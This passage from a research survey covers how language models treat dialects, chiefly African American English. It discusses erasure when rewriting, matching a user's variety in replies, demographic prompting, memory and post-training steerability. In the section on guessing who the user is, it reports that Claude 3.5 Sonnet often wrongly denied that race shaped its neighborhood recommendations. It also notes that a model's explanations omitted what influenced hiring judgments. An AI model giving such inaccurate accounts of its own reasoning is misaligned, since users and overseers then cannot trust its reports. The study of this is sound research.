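Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" lowered the average erasure rate by 29%, from 11.56% to 8.21%. Much of that drop came from no longer asking for a professional tone, since a prompt that asked only for clarity and grammar lowered the rate to 9.34%. Compared with that prompt, the request to preserve the writer's voice reduced erasure by only about 12%.

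Navneet and colleagues call the trade-off between keeping a writer's voice and keeping the meaning a myth, because the two scores were almost unrelated across individual outputs. But the five models' ranking on one score was the exact reverse of their ranking on the other. Mistral removed the most markers and stayed closest to the original meaning. Qwen3 removed the fewest and strayed furthest from it, so a model can keep markers simply because it edits badly.

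The larger gap in the study is that no speakers of these varieties were asked what they wanted. Someone who asks for a more professional email may be glad to lose "do the needful", in which case the model was right to remove it. But the model has failed if the writer wanted only the grammar fixed, or did not notice that the phrase was gone.

Writers can also drift toward the model's style as they write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) randomly assigned 118 Indian and American participants to write with or without a model's suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing toward Western styles and saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians. A locally built model may not prevent this. In a writing experiment in *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), an Indian model preserved Indian style no better than GPT-4o, and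 it suggested a barbecue to a participant writing about India's Independence Day.

### Replies in the user's dialect

When a chatbot answers a question, it writes in its own voice and has no writer's voice to preserve, but it can still move toward the user's. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, measured how far chatbots do this. They wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English, each with an SAE twin, and compared the replies:

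convergence = (D(replies to AAE) − D(replies to SAE)) / (D(AAE requests) − D(SAE requests))

D is the share of places where an AAE form could appear that actually contain one. If D is 50% in the AAE requests, 5% in the replies to them and zero in the other requests and replies, convergence is 0.1. Phrases that a reply copies from the request do not count.

Five deployed chatbots evidently adapt to how some users write, but hardly ever to AAE speakers. Convergence was at most 0.009 for AAE, compared with 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling and 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. The comparison is rough because the British spelling and Nigerian Pidgin figures count features per 100 words. Models also tend to continue AAE posts in SAE, which *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) treats as a bias to correct.

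Kou and colleagues distinguish between ignoring a user's dialect, using more of it than the user does, and imposing it on people who wrote in SAE. They leave it to a variety's speakers to decide whether a model should reply in it at all. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that chatbots should simply use more AAE.

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans about seven situations, from customer service to text messages. Most wanted the model either to use standard English or to let them choose between it and African American English (AAE). They preferred standard English for email. They were more accepting of automatic dialect detection for text messages, where the model completes what a person is writing to someone else.

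The same team tested whether models can write convincing AAE. After seeing a few genuine examples, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral continued transcribed interviews with Black Americans and posts from Twitter. A separate group of 228 Black Americans rated these continuations and the real ones from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), without knowing which were real.

On average, raters did not find the models' interview continuations mocking or offensive, but they thought GPT-4o mini's contained far more features of AAE than the interviewees' own words (1.18 against 0.18). Sandoval and colleagues take the results as a sign that models write credible AAE, but concede that some speakers could find so many features excessive. On the Twitter posts, raters leaned slightly toward calling Llama's versions mocking (0.14), but not the real posts (−0.79). One rater strongly agreed that a continuation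 by Mixtral was mocking. It included "ah managed tuh keep mah grades up", where the odd spellings add nothing to the grammar and make the speaker look uneducated.

A chatbot's imitation of a Black speaker may be unwelcome even when it is convincing. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 AAE speakers watched short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the color of a watch. One simulated assistant offered suggestions in SAE and another in AAE, and participants could accept each suggestion or rely on their own memory. A second group of 487 people did the same task with one assistant that used SAE and another that used Queer slang. The table shows which assistant scored higher among participants who noticed the difference in language, along with the effect size (Cohen's d).

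| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggestions | SAE, 0.12 | no significant difference |
| Trust | SAE, 0.19 | no significant difference |
| Satisfaction | SAE, 0.20 | no significant difference |
| Less frustration | SAE, 0.21 | SAE, 0.245 |
| Sense of social presence | no significant difference | slang, 0.23 |
| Overall preference | SAE, 0.44 | no significant difference |

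The researchers had expected the opposite. Most of the effects were small, and opinions varied. One AAE speaker said of the AAE assistant that "her answers felt more like me talking", while another thought it sounded "like a joke and not natural". Some objected in particular to AAE from a program that people who are not Black might have written.

The experiment tested adaptation under unfavorable conditions. Participants never wrote anything to the assistant, so its use of AAE wasn't based on how they wrote. GPT-4 had translated the assistant's stock phrases into AAE, and Basoah and colleagues kept only those that at least four of five raters recognized as AAE, which favors strongly dialectal phrases. The task was also impersonal. A chatbot that adopted a little of a user's phrasing in a casual conversation might fare better.

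Some participants preferred SAE because they thought AAE was improper English, much as French speakers in Montreal rated English voices above French ones. A chatbot that follows such preferences may reinforce the stigma behind them, but overruling the users would mean deciding for Black people how a machine should talk to them. A sensible default is to understand AAE fully, answer in plain standard English and use the dialect when someone asks for it. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several other kinds of English often found dialect features natural in a user's message but out of place in the assistant's answer. An AAE speaker told Fleisig and colleagues that a chatbot cannot make the small adjustments people make when they switch between ways of speaking, so its replies seemed slightly "off".

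### Equal treatment and relevant differences

The rule for judgments comes from the principle of equal treatment, that a model should treat people the same whatever their group. The principle protects individuals from other people's generalizations, and it is easy to test.

Ignoring group differences in every case, though, produces false and sometimes absurd answers. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) cite Google Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis and Claude's statement that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

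They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for distinguishing between two groups. One asks which headgear a shop with a no-hats rule may forbid a job applicant to wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to accommodate religious practice within reason. Two scores summarize the results:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

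A, B and C count the answers that pick the right group, the wrong group and neither group on questions where a difference between groups matters. D and E count the answers that pick either group on questions where the two should be treated alike. Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions where a difference matters, and wrongly picks a group on 200 questions where it doesn't. Its difference awareness, A/(A + B + C), is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness, A/(A + D + E), is 600/800, or 0.75.

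Gemma 2 and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on tests of difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently when the context calls for it. Prompts that told models to be unbiased generally lowered difference awareness. For example, a model's answer would change from the correct one, that women were overrepresented in an occupation, to the claim that neither sex was.

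A defender of equal treatment can accept most of these examples. The US draft has applied only to men, and a model can state this fact about the law without rating any individual man differently. The hijab is a harder case because an identical rule for everyone burdens some people more than others. Equal treatment is therefore a good default when a model judges individuals, but a poor one when it describes the world.

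A weakness in the case for difference awareness is that somebody has to decide which differences count. Some of the questions have contested answers. For example, the correct answer to whether there should be more effort to recruit Black Americans, white Americans or neither as management analysts is given as "Black Americans". Wang and colleagues reply that equal treatment also rests on values, that they state theirs openly, and that users can leave out the parts they reject. They also concede that recognizing differences in the wrong situation is discrimination and can make groups seem more fixed than they are. Prompts that encouraged models to identify more differences also led them to identify differences where there were none.

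Newer models still have this problem. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a difference mattered before answering. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, but the first decision was often poor. A difference mattered in exactly half of the questions in each set, yet GPT-5.6 Luna decided that it mattered in 96.7% of the questions about jobs and 10.6% of those about cultural appropriation. The prompt called the two options "Liberty" and "Difference", after the philosopher John Rawls, and these abstract labels may have confused the models. Even so, it would be risky to let a model decide by itself when a person's group is relevant.

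None of these questions is about dialect, which is also weaker evidence of group membership than an explicit statement. Difference awareness is a reason for a model to learn what "he be charging" means, but not to guess that the tenant is Black and base its advice on that guess.

### Conventions and social awareness

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, base appropriateness on the situation rather than the user's social group. A comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service assistant should behave differently, even with the same user. On their theory, appropriate behavior among strangers depends on norms, which exist because people conventionally approve of some behaviors and disapprove of others. These norms are often arbitrary, they change, and people follow many of them without being able to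 state them. Among friends and family, appropriate behavior depends more on their shared history.

This fits the finding by Sandoval and colleagues that AAE speakers reported different preferences for email and text messages. For the same reason, no fixed rule can settle the wording of the tenant's letter. Wording that suits a landlord she has known for ten years may not suit a management company.

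But conventions can be unjust, as the telephone experiments with landlords showed. A model that had learned perfectly what people approve of would also have learned their prejudice against AAE. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness can "stabilize bad behavior". They answer that norms are tools for living together, which people can change collectively, though not alone. That explains how an unjust norm might end, but not what a model should do in the meantime. A model can follow convention when wording a reply and let the user overrule it, but when judging a person it needs a principle that does not depend on convention, and equal treatment is one.

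Yang and colleagues call for socially aware language technologies, which would take account of who is speaking to whom, in what relationship and for what purpose. They distinguish this from personalization, which focuses on the individual. They want systems to learn from socially diverse data, adapt during a conversation and be able to explain how they used social information. They say that social awareness does not require a moral stance.

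That neutrality makes the proposal easy to abuse. A system that is better at recognizing class or race from a few sentences can also discriminate more effectively, and it could recommend products or neighborhoods according to stereotypes. The paper itself lists bias, privacy violations and misunderstood cultures among the risks. A defender could reply that withholding this ability offers little protection, because models already react to dialect without being asked to, and that a system that reported which cues it used would be easier to correct. But a model's explanations can omit what influenced its decision, as Claude's did in the hiring tests.

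Yang and colleagues also suggest that stereotypes, though crude and potentially harmful, can serve as a first guess about a person, which interaction then corrects. This can work in a conversation, where a user who gets unwanted slang can object in the next message. But a rental applicant cannot correct a model that has ranked her low because of her dialect, since she never talks to it and will probably not learn why she was turned down.

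## Adapting through the prompt, the user's profile and memory

The simplest way to make a model with fixed parameters take account of a person or a situation is to put information about them in its context. For the tenant who wants help with a letter to her landlord, that information could come from five sources:

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Write the letter in plain standard English." |
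| Social description | "The user is a Black woman with a high school education." |
| Local norm | "Tenants here talk to the manager before they write." |
| Conversation history | Her earlier messages, including "he be charging" |
| Stored memory | "Rents an apartment. Has paid late twice." |

An instruction tells the model what to do. With the other four, the model has to infer how the information should affect its reply, and it can rely on a stereotype to do so.

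### Describing a social group

Sociodemographic prompting puts a description of a person's social group in the prompt so that the model takes it into account. Researchers usually test it by asking a model how someone with a certain profile would rate a text and comparing the answer with real people's ratings.

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, added demographic profiles to the prompts of 17 models and tested them on seven datasets. One prompt asked how toxic a comment would seem to a liberal white woman aged 25 to 34 with a master's degree. Adding profiles changed up to 80% of a model's labels and raised accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, but the results depended heavily on the model and the wording. The researchers knew the raters' real profiles for only two datasets, where the largest model, InstructGPT, improved from 43% to 44% in predicting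 individual raters' toxicity labels and from 34% to 37% on sentiment. For the other five, they used profiles from unrelated raters, so those results cannot show whether a model predicted a group's views.

Later studies compared models with the groups that the prompts named. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, used 43,402 ratings by 971 people of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. They compared whole distributions of ratings, because an average can hide disagreement. In one of their examples, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment on a five-point scale. The men all chose the second or third point. Two of the women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average. The match between a model and a group is:

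s = 1 − (1/4) Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, for k = 1 to 4

Pₖ is the total probability the model gives to the k lowest ratings, and Qₖ is the share of the group that chose them. The score s is 1 minus the average difference between Pₖ and Qₖ, so a perfect match scores 1. When the prompt asked for a woman's view, a 70-billion-parameter Llama put 84% of its probability on the lowest rating. The four differences between Pₖ and Qₖ were 0.34, 0.47, 0.24 and 0.25, so s was about 0.67. For the men, s was 0.91.

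Without a profile, the 23 open-weight models matched white and college-educated raters best. Eleven of the models were available both before and after post-training. Before post-training, adding a profile improved the match for every group. After post-training, it improved the match with white raters and with men, but worsened it with women and with Asian and Black raters. The match worsened most for Black raters, by 0.033 overall and 0.074 on offensiveness. A loss of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's probability one step in the wrong direction.

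The next table shows how far some groups' average ratings differed from everyone's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far the profile moved the post-trained models:

| Task and group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, white | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |
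| Politeness, Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile moves a model toward a stereotype of the group. The result for women is the best support for this, since they rated offensiveness almost exactly like everyone else but the models predicted they would be more offended. The result for Black raters is less clear. The models' default ratings were closest to those of white raters, which were 0.018 below the average, so an accurate shift would have been nearer 0.070 than 0.052.

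Without profiles, the models rated the emails as much less polite than people did. Adding a profile tended to raise the models' ratings whichever group it named, and this often brought them closer to people's ratings. A developer who saw only the better score could wrongly conclude that the model understood the group.

Longer profiles do not reliably help. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of up to nine attributes on five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. On toxicity, four of the five agreed with human raters best when the prompt included one to three attributes. On politeness, four did best with no profile. Adding race cut DeepSeek's agreement on politeness from 0.244 to 0.101, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

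The researchers conclude that agreement peaks at one to three attributes, but their method exaggerates the peak. They compared the best result for each number of attributes, and there are 56 ways to choose three of the eight attributes but only one way to include all eight. This problem does not affect their finding that the full profile often did significantly worse than no profile.

The wording of a persona prompt also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways to introduce a persona, from "a Hispanic woman" to a name such as "Ms. Garcia". However it is worded, a group label is a poor substitute for information about the individual. Occhipinti and colleagues cite studies in which people's own past ratings or values predicted their judgments better than demographic labels did. The tenant will probably get a better letter by saying how she wants to sound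 than by stating her race.

### Supplying the local norm

When the prompt states what a group considers proper, the model doesn't have to guess. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this helps, using 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one story, a dinner guest eats everything on his plate to show how much he likes the food, and the model has to say whether this is acceptable. The expected answer for Egypt is no, because guests there should leave a little food as a sign of abundance.

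The researchers gave each model one of three kinds of context: the country, the country plus a general value such as appreciation of the host's effort, or the rule itself.

| Context | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 51–56% | not tested |
| Country and value | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| Rule | 81.8% (Mistral 7B), 87.6% (GPT-4) | 95.6% |

Guessing would score about 33%. GPT-4's score may be too high because it also wrote the stories. The human scores come from small groups of graduate students, who for the middle row judged only stories from their own countries (India, China and South Korea). Their local knowledge explains part of the gap between them and the models in that row.

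Even when given the rule, the best models got only 42% of the "neutral" stories right. In these stories the rule does not apply, as when a rule about complimenting food is paired with a man who shares his lunch with a friend. The benchmark's answer is "neutral", but "yes" is a sensible answer to whether sharing lunch is acceptable, so some of the errors may come from the labels.

Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones probably know more etiquette. Stating a very local norm explicitly should still help, but someone has to think to supply it, and it may not fit the person. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their source describes only the dominant culture of each country. A supplied norm can also be unjust. For example, an employer who writes that "clients expect proper English" gives the model a reason to mark down applicants who use AAE.

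### Guessing who the user is

Most users neither describe themselves nor state norms, but their messages contain hints. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied how such hints affect recommendations of American universities and of neighborhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. They sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven models. In some requests the user stated their race, while in others the user only mentioned something associated with a race, such as volunteering for an organization that serves Black communities, or wrote in an associated dialect. They then looked up what share of each recommended university's students or neighborhood's residents were of the user's race.

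Stating a race raised that share most for nonwhite users. Associations had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none. The weak effect of dialect contrasts with the matched-guise results, but the task was different. The researchers also varied mostly grammar, so a fuller version of the dialect might have had more effect.

Someone who adds "keep in mind, I am Black" is probably asking the model to consider race, but a student who mentions volunteering is not asking for that and may not be Black. Steering such a student toward particular neighborhoods could do harm, given the history of racial exclusion in American housing.

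The researchers also asked the models whether race had influenced their recommendations. For Black users, the neighborhoods that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended averaged 36.5% Black residents when it answered yes and 17.1% when it answered no, compared with 12.5% when a request contained no hint of race. The denials were therefore wrong on average, although the gap between 17.1% and 12.5% is small enough that many of them may have been true. A user cannot rely on the model's answer to learn whether race influenced a recommendation.

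When prompts contained no hint of the user's race, the recommendations resembled those for white users, so a Black student who wanted a historically Black college had to mention race. But mentioning it could narrow the choice too far. Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighborhoods to Black users that were home to only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, compared with over half for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

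A model can also gradually infer a user's group over a conversation. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) scripted 14,000 conversations in which a user asked three small open models about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. They tested for such inferences with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the user's group from the model's internal states. After six rounds on topics stereotypically associated with Asians, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

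The guess rarely appeared when the user asked about it directly. But after a user mentioned stereotypically Asian interests and asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop when it should have asked which culture the user meant.

Stating an identity did not always prevent stereotyping. When users stated one gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the share of Gemma's answers that mentioned the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points. These answers are better evidence than the probe's classifications, because the probe tended to classify users of Llama and Gemma as children even after neutral conversations. The researchers could largely correct the models' internal states when the user had stated an identity. Otherwise, the correction generally failed, and the answers mentioned the stereotyped group even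 more often.

The form of the cue also affects how a model responds. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared names, explicit statements and earlier conversations in seven models. In one example, Gemma 3 answered "yes" to a health question with no information about the user. It answered "no" to every user who stated a gender, but "yes" to everyone when the only cue was an earlier conversation. Explicit cues produced more bias overall but are rare in real use, so tests that rely on them may overstate the bias most users experience.

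### What memory adds

ChatGPT saves a detail for later conversations when the user asks it to or when the model picks it out as potentially useful, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). A user who has explained the stressed "BIN" once may not have to explain it again. But memory also prolongs mistakes. If a chatbot infers from a late payment that the tenant is poor and saves this, it may treat the guess as a fact when it later gives advice about savings or colleges.

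A pilot experiment in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had models update a record of the user after each of eight messages. The record had fields for demographics, personality and predictions as well as observed facts. The prompt told the models to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The paper says this rule imitates real memory systems, but concedes that it makes entries pile up by design. The rule risks preserving stereotypes, because users are unlikely to contradict a guess they cannot see. In Tomašev and colleagues' terms, the record has a low λ and lags behind changes in the person.

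Even accurate facts about a user can worsen a model's performance. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) added user profiles to the memory of 15 models and tested their understanding of emotions. Performance changed significantly in 11 models and fell in nearly all of those. The paper recommends that developers check for accuracy gaps between groups on tasks where the user's identity should not matter. Additional preference training reduced the bias.

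Memory can also preserve a user's prejudices about other people, which may then affect how the model compares job applicants in a later request. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) describes a remedy in which a second model inspects each retrieved memory and attaches a warning if it finds bias. In the paper's example, the second model attaches a warning to a memory based on the assumption that mental flexibility declines steadily with age. The remedy protects people only from prejudices that the second model recognizes, and that model would probably miss a dislike of someone's dialect more often than an open remark about age.

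### How training can weaken steerability

Information in the context helps only if the model can use it. In-context steerability is how faithfully a model adopts a perspective when prompted to. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes it from the model's default, which is how the model answers when the prompt specifies no perspective. A chatbot that suggests meat dishes until a user mentions being vegan has a narrow default but good steerability. If it kept suggesting meat after that, its steerability would be poor.

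They tested whether post-training makes models harder to steer as well as narrowing their default answers. Their 2,953 questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible, which reflects how people feel about uncertainty. The other five values concern hierarchy, individualism, competition, long-term thinking and indulgence.

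For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, which made 12 copies per model. They did this with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions for both sides. The researchers also measured recognition, by describing a principle and asking which answer fitted it. These are Llama's average results on questions it had not seen in training:

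| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default starts at 50% because the copies cover both sides of every value. The results were almost the same for questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. The model had evidently learned to favor a value, not just particular answers. The other two models showed the same pattern.

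Most failures to follow an instruction occurred because the model could not identify which answer fit, not because it identified the right answer and chose the other. The researchers therefore gave the trained Llama copies further training only on recognition questions. The last column of the table shows the results after this training, with steerability recovered and the default mostly unchanged.

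The repair had side effects. In one of the 12 copies, the share of answers on the trained side fell to 35%, and another copy gave usable written answers only 21% of the time. The recovery does not prove that poor recognition caused the loss. The recognition prompts closely resemble the steering prompts, so practice on one may have helped directly with the other.

A second experiment, which trained Llama on political survey questions toward the majority views of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, gives more reason for doubt. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. The initial 13% is also relevant to sociodemographic prompting, because it shows that before this training the model could rarely match both groups to their majority answers.

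The loss was much milder when the models wrote answers in their own words. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 7 fully supports the requested side and 4 is neutral. When Llama was prompted for the side it had been trained against, its average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Its answers still leaned toward the requested side, although it almost always picked the other side in the multiple-choice version. Someone seeking free-form advice would therefore notice less of the loss than an employer who has the model choose between fixed options.

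### Why small majorities can take over

Developers usually combine the preferences of many raters, who disagree. Dierking and colleagues simulated this with reinforcement learning on a reward model. In theory, this training leads to the following probability for answer y to prompt x:

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Here π_base is the model before training, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original model. If two answers start out equally likely and one gets 0.1 more reward, training with β = 10 makes it about 2.7 times (e¹) as likely as the other, and training with β = 50 makes it about 148 times (e⁵) as likely.

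The researchers reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the reward model's training questions, as if 25% of raters had disagreed. At the highest β, the trained side made up 93% of default answers, about the same as with unanimous raters. With 45% disagreement, that share fell to 70%. The view of a sizable minority can therefore almost disappear from a model's default answers, even when the raters represent the population fairly.

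To prevent this, Dierking and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the training objective:

maximize E[r] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base) − (1/η) KL(p ‖ q)

KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first two terms are the usual objective. In the third, p is how often the model expresses each perspective, q is the mix the developer wants, and a smaller η enforces that mix more strictly. The researchers prove that the best solution changes only how often each perspective appears, and leaves the relative probabilities of answers within a perspective as ordinary training would set them. The new shares are:

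p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, where α = β / (β + η)

Suppose ordinary training would give two perspectives shares of 90% and 10%, the target gives each 50%, and β equals η, so α is 0.5. The square roots of 0.9 × 0.5 and 0.1 × 0.5 are about 0.671 and 0.224. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 75% and 25%. If η stays fixed, every perspective with a share in the target keeps some share, however large β becomes.

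The practical version, stance-distribution matching, has another model rate the position of each answer. The researchers tried it twice, each time rewarding one side of one value and setting a target mix of positions for another. In the first run, the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% of default answers, while the distance between the other value's mix and its target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the rewarded side rose from 82% to 91% and the distance fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The method controls the mix only across all relevant questions, so a model could still answer each question one-sidedly. The researchers have not tested whether the method preserves steerability.

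Dierking and colleagues used one-sided training to isolate a cause, not to describe deployed models, which developers train for many purposes at once. However, they cite an earlier study by Sorensen and colleagues, which found that released post-trained models were less steerable than the same models before post-training. Occhipinti and colleagues' results are consistent with this finding, because profiles helped every group before post-training but not every group after it.

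None of the six values concerns dialect, and a target mix of answers would suit only part of that problem. A developer could reasonably want a model to vary its advice on planning a trip, where both answers are legitimate. But a model should never rate a tenant lower because she wrote "he be charging".

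## Changing the parameters or the internal activations

A prompt helps only if somebody thinks to write it. Developers can instead build the adjustment into the model by training it on different text, attaching an adapter, or using activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal states while it runs. All of these methods need examples of the dialect, and so far most have come from programs that imitate its speakers.

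### Training with time and place

The right word in "I enjoyed the ____ game this weekend" depends on where and when it was written. In *LMSOC*, Kulkarni, Mishra and Haghighi (2021) gave a model this information as a vector (a list of numbers) alongside the words.

The three Twitter researchers first built a network linking each city to the cities geographically nearest to it. A standard algorithm then gave each city a vector, with similar vectors for cities close together in the network. The researchers added the vector for the writer's city to each training sentence as if it were another word, then trained BERT, a model that predicts missing words, in the usual way. The vectors stayed fixed, so the model had to learn how the words depended on them.

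The training text was 10 million tweets from ten US cities. In the test, the model completed sentences such as "I reside in the state of ____" for the 50 largest cities, most of which were not in the training set. The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct answer in the model's list, so a model that always ranked the correct answer second would score 0.5.

| Model | Home state | Popular football team |
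|---|---|---|
| BERT without location | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| BERT with an arbitrary code for each city | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| BERT with city vectors | 0.78 | 0.15 |

A model can't use a code for a new city until someone retrains the model, whereas a new city's vector resembles those of neighboring cities. The model still scored poorly on football. For Austin, Texas, it listed Alabama, Michigan, Florida and Atlanta before the Texans.

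Kulkarni and colleagues did the same with years, linking each year to the ones before and after it. In a test on made-up text in which a new president took office every five years, the model could often output the correct president for a year missing from its training. But that president's name had appeared in the training text with a nearby year. A vector for next year could not give a model information about a norm that nobody had written about yet.

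The experiments covered facts about places and dates, not dialect or manners. A current chatbot can also read "the user lives in Tampa" in its prompt, so a special vector is less necessary. And if a developer used neighborhoods instead of cities, the vector could act as a proxy for race.

### Dialect text made by rules

Training a model to understand AAE takes a lot of AAE text, which is scarce in filtered web collections. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) therefore wrote Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites SAE text in 50 dialects of English. Each of its 189 rules covers one grammatical feature that linguists have recorded in an atlas of English varieties. The program analyzes a sentence's grammar to find where a rule applies, then makes the change, for example turning "There's some food in the fridge" into "It's some food in the fridge". It always applies a feature that the atlas lists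 as obligatory in the dialect, and applies a rare one 30% of the time.

Because the rules are meant to preserve meaning, the answers to a rewritten question stay correct. A developer can thus turn almost any existing training set into a dialect version without paying anyone to label it again. The researchers did this with a set of questions about short passages and used it to train RoBERTa, one of the models in the matched-guise study. The scores measure how closely its answers matched the correct ones:

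| Training questions | Tested on SAE | Tested on AAE | Tested on Singapore English |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 81.8 | 76.6 | 68.8 |
| Rule-made AAE | 81.6 | 81.1 | 69.2 |
| Rule-made Singapore English | 81.5 | 78.7 | 80.2 |
| Features of all dialects mixed | 80.6 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

Training on one dialect nearly closed the gap for that dialect and barely lowered the SAE score, but training on AAE hardly helped with Singapore English. Training on the mixture helped with both dialects but lowered the SAE score by 1.2 points.

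The same rules produced the training and test questions, so these scores show that a model can learn the rules, but not whether it has learned the dialect. Ziems and colleagues had 72 people check about 19,000 sentence pairs, and each of the 92 rules they tested was at least 81% accurate. But errors add up when several rules apply to one sentence, and speakers fully accepted only 66.1% of the rewritten Indian English questions. Only one of the 72 checkers spoke urban AAE.

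Indian speakers then corrected the faulty questions. On the corrected set, RoBERTa scored 77.7 after training on SAE and 80.5 after training on rule-generated Indian English, so the artificial text helped. But the corrected questions were still based on the program's output, and the team made no such set for AAE.

The rules also omit vocabulary, because no general rule predicts it. *VALUE* (2022), an earlier version for AAE alone, warns that its sentences may contain too many dialect features and that real speakers vary their use of these features with the situation. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that rewriting by AAE speakers lowered accuracy more than rules did. *Harnessing Test-time Adaptation for NLU tasks Involving Dialects of English* (2025) reports that in many cases a model fine-tuned on SAE outperformed one fine-tuned on dialect data.

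### An adapter for one dialect

Retraining all of a model's parameters for every dialect is expensive, and the developer then has to store a full copy for each. An adapter avoids this. In the most common kind, called LoRA, the developer keeps a large matrix of parameters W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training changes only B and A, and removing them restores the original model exactly.

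Held, Ziems and Yang (2023), in *TADA*, trained an adapter of a different design to make a dialect sentence look like SAE to the rest of the model:

1. They took 1,000 SAE sentences and had Multi-VALUE rewrite them in the dialect.
2. They ran each SAE sentence through the unchanged model and recorded the vector that summarizes it, s.
3. They ran the dialect version through the model with the adapter, which gave another vector, d.
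4. They adjusted the adapter to shrink the distance between s and d.

A second network classified the two kinds of sentences from the model's internal states, and the adapter simultaneously learned to make it misclassify them. This added only 0.3 points to the final result. Training took about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

The dialect adapter works with task adapters trained on SAE, so a developer needs one for each dialect rather than one for each combination of dialect and task. On seven language tasks, RoBERTa averaged 83.5 in SAE and 74.7 in rule-generated AAE. The dialect adapter raised the AAE average to 77.5. Gains for other dialects ranged from 0.3 points for Indian English to 3.9 for Singapore English.

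The AAE gain came mostly from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the score rose from 14.1 to 29.5. On the other six tasks, the average gain was less than 1 point. Adapters trained separately for each task on AAE text generated by rules did better, averaging 80.8.

This design would suit cases where a model should ignore dialect. If s and d were identical, everything the model computed from them would be identical too, including any judgment of the writer. But Held and colleagues measured accuracy, not prejudice, and an adapter that closes a third of the accuracy gap leaves plenty of difference between s and d that could still lead to prejudiced judgments. The design would not suit a request to write in AAE, because it removes the information about how the user writes.

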